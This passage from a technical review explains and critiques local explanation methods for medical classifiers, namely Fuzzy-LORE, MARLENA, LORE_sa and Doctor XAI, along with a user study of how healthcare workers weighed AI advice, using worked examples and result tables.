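In the paper's example, a fuzzy random forest predicts whether a 61-year-old patient with an HbA1c of 9 has a high risk of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The rule "HbA1c is more than 9 → high risk" has a confidence of 0.757. Since the patient meets this condition to a degree of 0.8, the rule's support must be 0.757/0.8 ≈ 0.95. If the rule also required a weight category that the patient fit only to a degree of 0.6, the confidence would fall to 0.6 · 0.95 = 0.57.

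A second rule, "HbA1c is 6 to 7 and microalbuminuria is correct → low risk", also requires a normal amount of protein in the urine. Its confidence is 0 because an HbA1c of 9 does not belong to the category "6 to 7" at all. To test it as a counterfactual rule, Fuzzy-LORE replaces the membership degree μ with 1 − μ, which here changes 0 to 1. The confidence rises to 0.78, above 0.757, so Fuzzy-LORE keeps the rule. It then builds a counterfactual instance by setting HbA1c to 6.5, the middle of the category, and leaving everything else unchanged.

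Replacing μ with 1 − μ can have the side effect of discarding a small improvement in blood sugar and recommending a large one. The patient belongs to the category "8 to 9" by a degree of 0.2, so a rule that required this category would get a degree of only 0.8. With a support of 0.9, its confidence would be 0.72, which is too low to keep. A rule with the same support that required "6 to 7" would get a degree of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, so the method would keep it.

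These are the results for the 1,111 diabetic patients in the test set:

| Method | Hit | Fidelity | Agreement on counterfactual instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Guided-LORE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| C-LORE-F | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Fuzzy-LORE | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The choice of value probably explains part of the clear improvement in the last column, because LORE's values lie just past the tree's threshold, while Fuzzy-LORE's lie in the middle of a category. But C-LORE-F, which uses an ordinary tree, already achieves more than half of the gain over LORE.

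The test covers only one black box and one data set, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the data are private. The data also seem easy, since LORE scored 0.79 here, compared with 0.43 for the fuzzy forests on all three data sets in 2021. Hospital staff in Reus use this classifier, which is right for about 80% of patients.

Fuzzy-LORE handles only two classes. A later paper, *Multi-Class Fuzzy-LORE* (2023), extends it to more.

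### Several labels at once

A multi-label classifier predicts yes or no for each label separately, so it can predict both diabetes and hypertension for one patient. With 14 labels, it has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible outputs. LORE divides neighbours into only two groups, which is too crude for multi-label predictions because a neighbour that differs from x on one label would count the same as one that differs on all 14.

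Panigutti, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Explaining Multi-Label Black-Box Classifiers for Health Applications* (2020), introduced MARLENA, which measures how many labels differ. It first selects a small core of real cases close to x. The "mixed" version takes 70% of them for their similar features and 30% for their similar labels. The "unified" version uses one combined distance, in which m is the number of features and l the number of labels:

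distance = m/(m + l) · (feature distance) + l/(m + l) · (label distance)

The weight of the labels therefore depends on the number of columns in the data. It is 24% for a survey with 44 features and 14 labels, but only 3% for medical reports with 1,449 word features and 45 labels.

MARLENA estimates the distribution of each feature within the core and draws 1,000 artificial neighbours from these distributions. The black box labels them, and MARLENA fits a tree whose leaves each carry a set of labels. The path x follows through the tree gives a rule such as {60 < age ≤ 70, BMI > 36.2, hyperglycemia = yes} → diabetes, hypertension, hypothyroidism. MARLENA doesn't produce counterfactual rules.

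Its tests are unusually informative because they measure fidelity on real neighbours as well as synthetic ones. These are the F1 scores for the mixed version, with synthetic neighbours first and real ones second:

| Black box | Yeast genes | Women's health survey | Medical reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Support vector machine | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.95 / 0.92 |
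| Neural network | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.81 |

The two scores are close in seven of the nine cells. In the other two, a tree that seems almost perfect on generated inputs does badly on real people. Panigutti and colleagues attribute this to the survey data, where the selected real cases lie far apart, so the neighbours drawn from them are no longer local.

The hit scores confirm the problem. For multi-label data, the hit is the share of labels on which the tree and the black box agree for x. With the neural network on the survey data, MARLENA's hit was 0.82, while a single global tree scored 0.99. The women in this survey have 3.5 of the 14 labels on average, so a tree that predicted no labels would score about 0.75. MARLENA's rules for this network had 2.9 conditions, compared with 14.9 for the global tree, but short rules are of little use if they lead to the wrong labels.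 On the yeast data, MARLENA had shorter rules and a higher hit for two of the three black boxes.

LORE_sa also handles several labels and adds counterfactual rules. Its genetic algorithm needs little change because the distance measure it uses to compare lists of probabilities works for any number of labels. In the published example, a random forest assigns two disease classes, 12 and 38, to a medical report. The factual rule lists words that are present or absent in the report. According to the counterfactual rules, the forest would have returned only one class if "cough" had been absent and either "pneumonia" had been absent or "hypertrophy" had been present.

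A rule of this kind describes words rather than symptoms, and the word "pneumonia" also appears in reports that rule pneumonia out. Any change to the set of labels counts as a different outcome, so a counterfactual rule may describe a change that removes one diagnosis when the doctor wanted to know about another.

### Patient histories

*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) adapted the approach to sequences of hospital visits. The black box was Doctor AI, a recurrent neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from those at earlier visits. Each diagnosis has a code from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The digits before the dot give the general condition, so 276.1 and 276.2 are both disorders of fluid and acid-base balance.

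Doctor XAI starts with the real patients whose histories are most similar to x. It compares two codes by their positions in the ICD-9 hierarchy:

similarity = 2D / (d₁ + d₂ + 2D)

D is the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy to the lowest category that contains both codes, and d₁ and d₂ are the steps from that category to each code. *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2023) describes a hierarchy in which category 276 is three steps below the top. Codes 276.1 and 276.2 are each one step below that category, so their similarity is 6/(1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. Two codes that share only the top of the hierarchy have a similarity of 0. Doctor XAI combines these values into a distance between visits and then into a distance between whole histories that allows for different timing.

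It then creates synthetic patients by deleting diagnoses from the real neighbours. It picks one code at random and removes every code with the same first digits. For example, one patient has this history, with each visit in brackets:

- **Before:** [276.1, 276.2], [276.4, 530.1], [507, 530], [276.2, 530.19]
- **After removing 276:** [ ], [530.1], [507, 530], [530.19]

Deleting codes one by one would allow 2⁷ = 128 versions of this history, many of which would remove one code for a disorder but keep another. Restricting deletions to whole categories reduces the number to 2³ = 8.

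This makes the neighbours more medically plausible than random changes would, but the hierarchy groups diseases by type and does not record which disease causes which. Removing diabetes (250) would therefore leave a patient with diabetic retinopathy (362.0) but no diabetes, which makes no clinical sense.

Doctor XAI only deletes codes, but the neighbours come from other patients, whose histories can include diagnoses that x lacks. The rules can therefore mention those diagnoses.

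A decision tree cannot take a sequence as input, so Doctor XAI turns each code into one number. A code scores 1/2 for appearing at the last visit, 1/4 for the one before, 1/8 for the one before that, and so on. In the original history above, 276.2 appears at the first and last of four visits and scores 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625. A split on this score therefore depends on when the code appeared. In the paper's example, 584.5 > 0.12 means that the patient had this kidney diagnosis at least once in the last three visits.

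Panigutti and colleagues explained Doctor AI's ten most likely diagnosis groups for 1,000 intensive-care patients. They compared Doctor XAI with two versions that change features at random and independently of each other. For each, they fitted one tree to the real neighbours and another to the synthetic ones, and tested both on synthetic neighbours that they had held back. These are the fidelity scores with ten real neighbours:

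| Choice of real neighbours | Changes | Tree fitted to real neighbours | Tree fitted to synthetic neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By ICD-9 hierarchy | Delete a category | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| By ICD-9 hierarchy | Random | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| By shared codes | Random | 0.71 | 0.77 |

They conclude that medical knowledge helps the tree imitate the black box, but it also seems to make the test easier. The first two rows of the table use the same real neighbours, so the trees in the third column should be almost identical, yet they score 0.81 on one set of test neighbours and 0.70 on the other. Much of the difference between 0.89 and 0.73 may therefore come from the test inputs rather than from a better tree.

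The claim that synthetic neighbours improve fidelity holds with ten real neighbours, but not always with 30. For the version without the hierarchy, the tree fitted to 30 real neighbours had a fidelity of 0.69, compared with 0.47 for the tree fitted to synthetic neighbours.

The hit scores, between 0.93 and 1.00, are not very informative, because a tree can score 0.93 without choosing any of the same diagnosis groups as Doctor AI. Doctor AI chooses ten of 272 groups, so a tree that chose ten different ones would still agree with it on 252. Two of the trees fitted to 50 real neighbours had a hit score of 0.93, and their fidelity was only 0.12 and 0.10.

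Doctor AI also performed poorly on these data. The ten groups it rated most likely included 35% of the diagnoses at the next visit, while a list of the patient's most frequent earlier diagnoses included 38%.

### How healthcare workers used the explanations

*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment that tested Doctor XAI's explanations with 31 healthcare workers. The analysis covered 28 of them, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Participants read a patient's history and estimated the percentage chance of a heart attack in the near future. They then saw Doctor AI's prediction and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this for two patients, once with the prediction alone and once with the prediction and an explanation, which highlighted the relevant diagnoses and showed missing ones that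 would have changed the prediction.

The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

The prediction was always a heart attack, which counts as 100%. A nurse who moved from 40% to 60% would have a weight of advice of (60 − 40)/(100 − 40) ≈ 0.33. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one (p = 0.002), so at least half of the participants did not change their estimate when they saw no explanation.

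The explanations did not significantly change the participants' confidence in their estimates, their stated trust in the system or their intention to use it. Many found the explanation unsatisfying. One doctor complained that there was too much on the screen, which made the decision take longer. Panigutti and colleagues note that participants relied more on the advice even though they thought poorly of the explanation, and suggest that this may be a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

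Every prediction in the experiment was correct, so the results can't show whether the explanations improved judgement. An explanation that persuades people whether or not the prediction is right, as ABELE's images seemed to do in the skin-lesion survey, would have produced the same result. The formula also doesn't account for direction, so a participant who moved away from the prediction would count as having followed it.

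In the 2023 article, Panigutti and colleagues redesigned the interface using comments from healthcare workers. They report evidence that explanations increase trust in the system, but again only when its predictions are correct.
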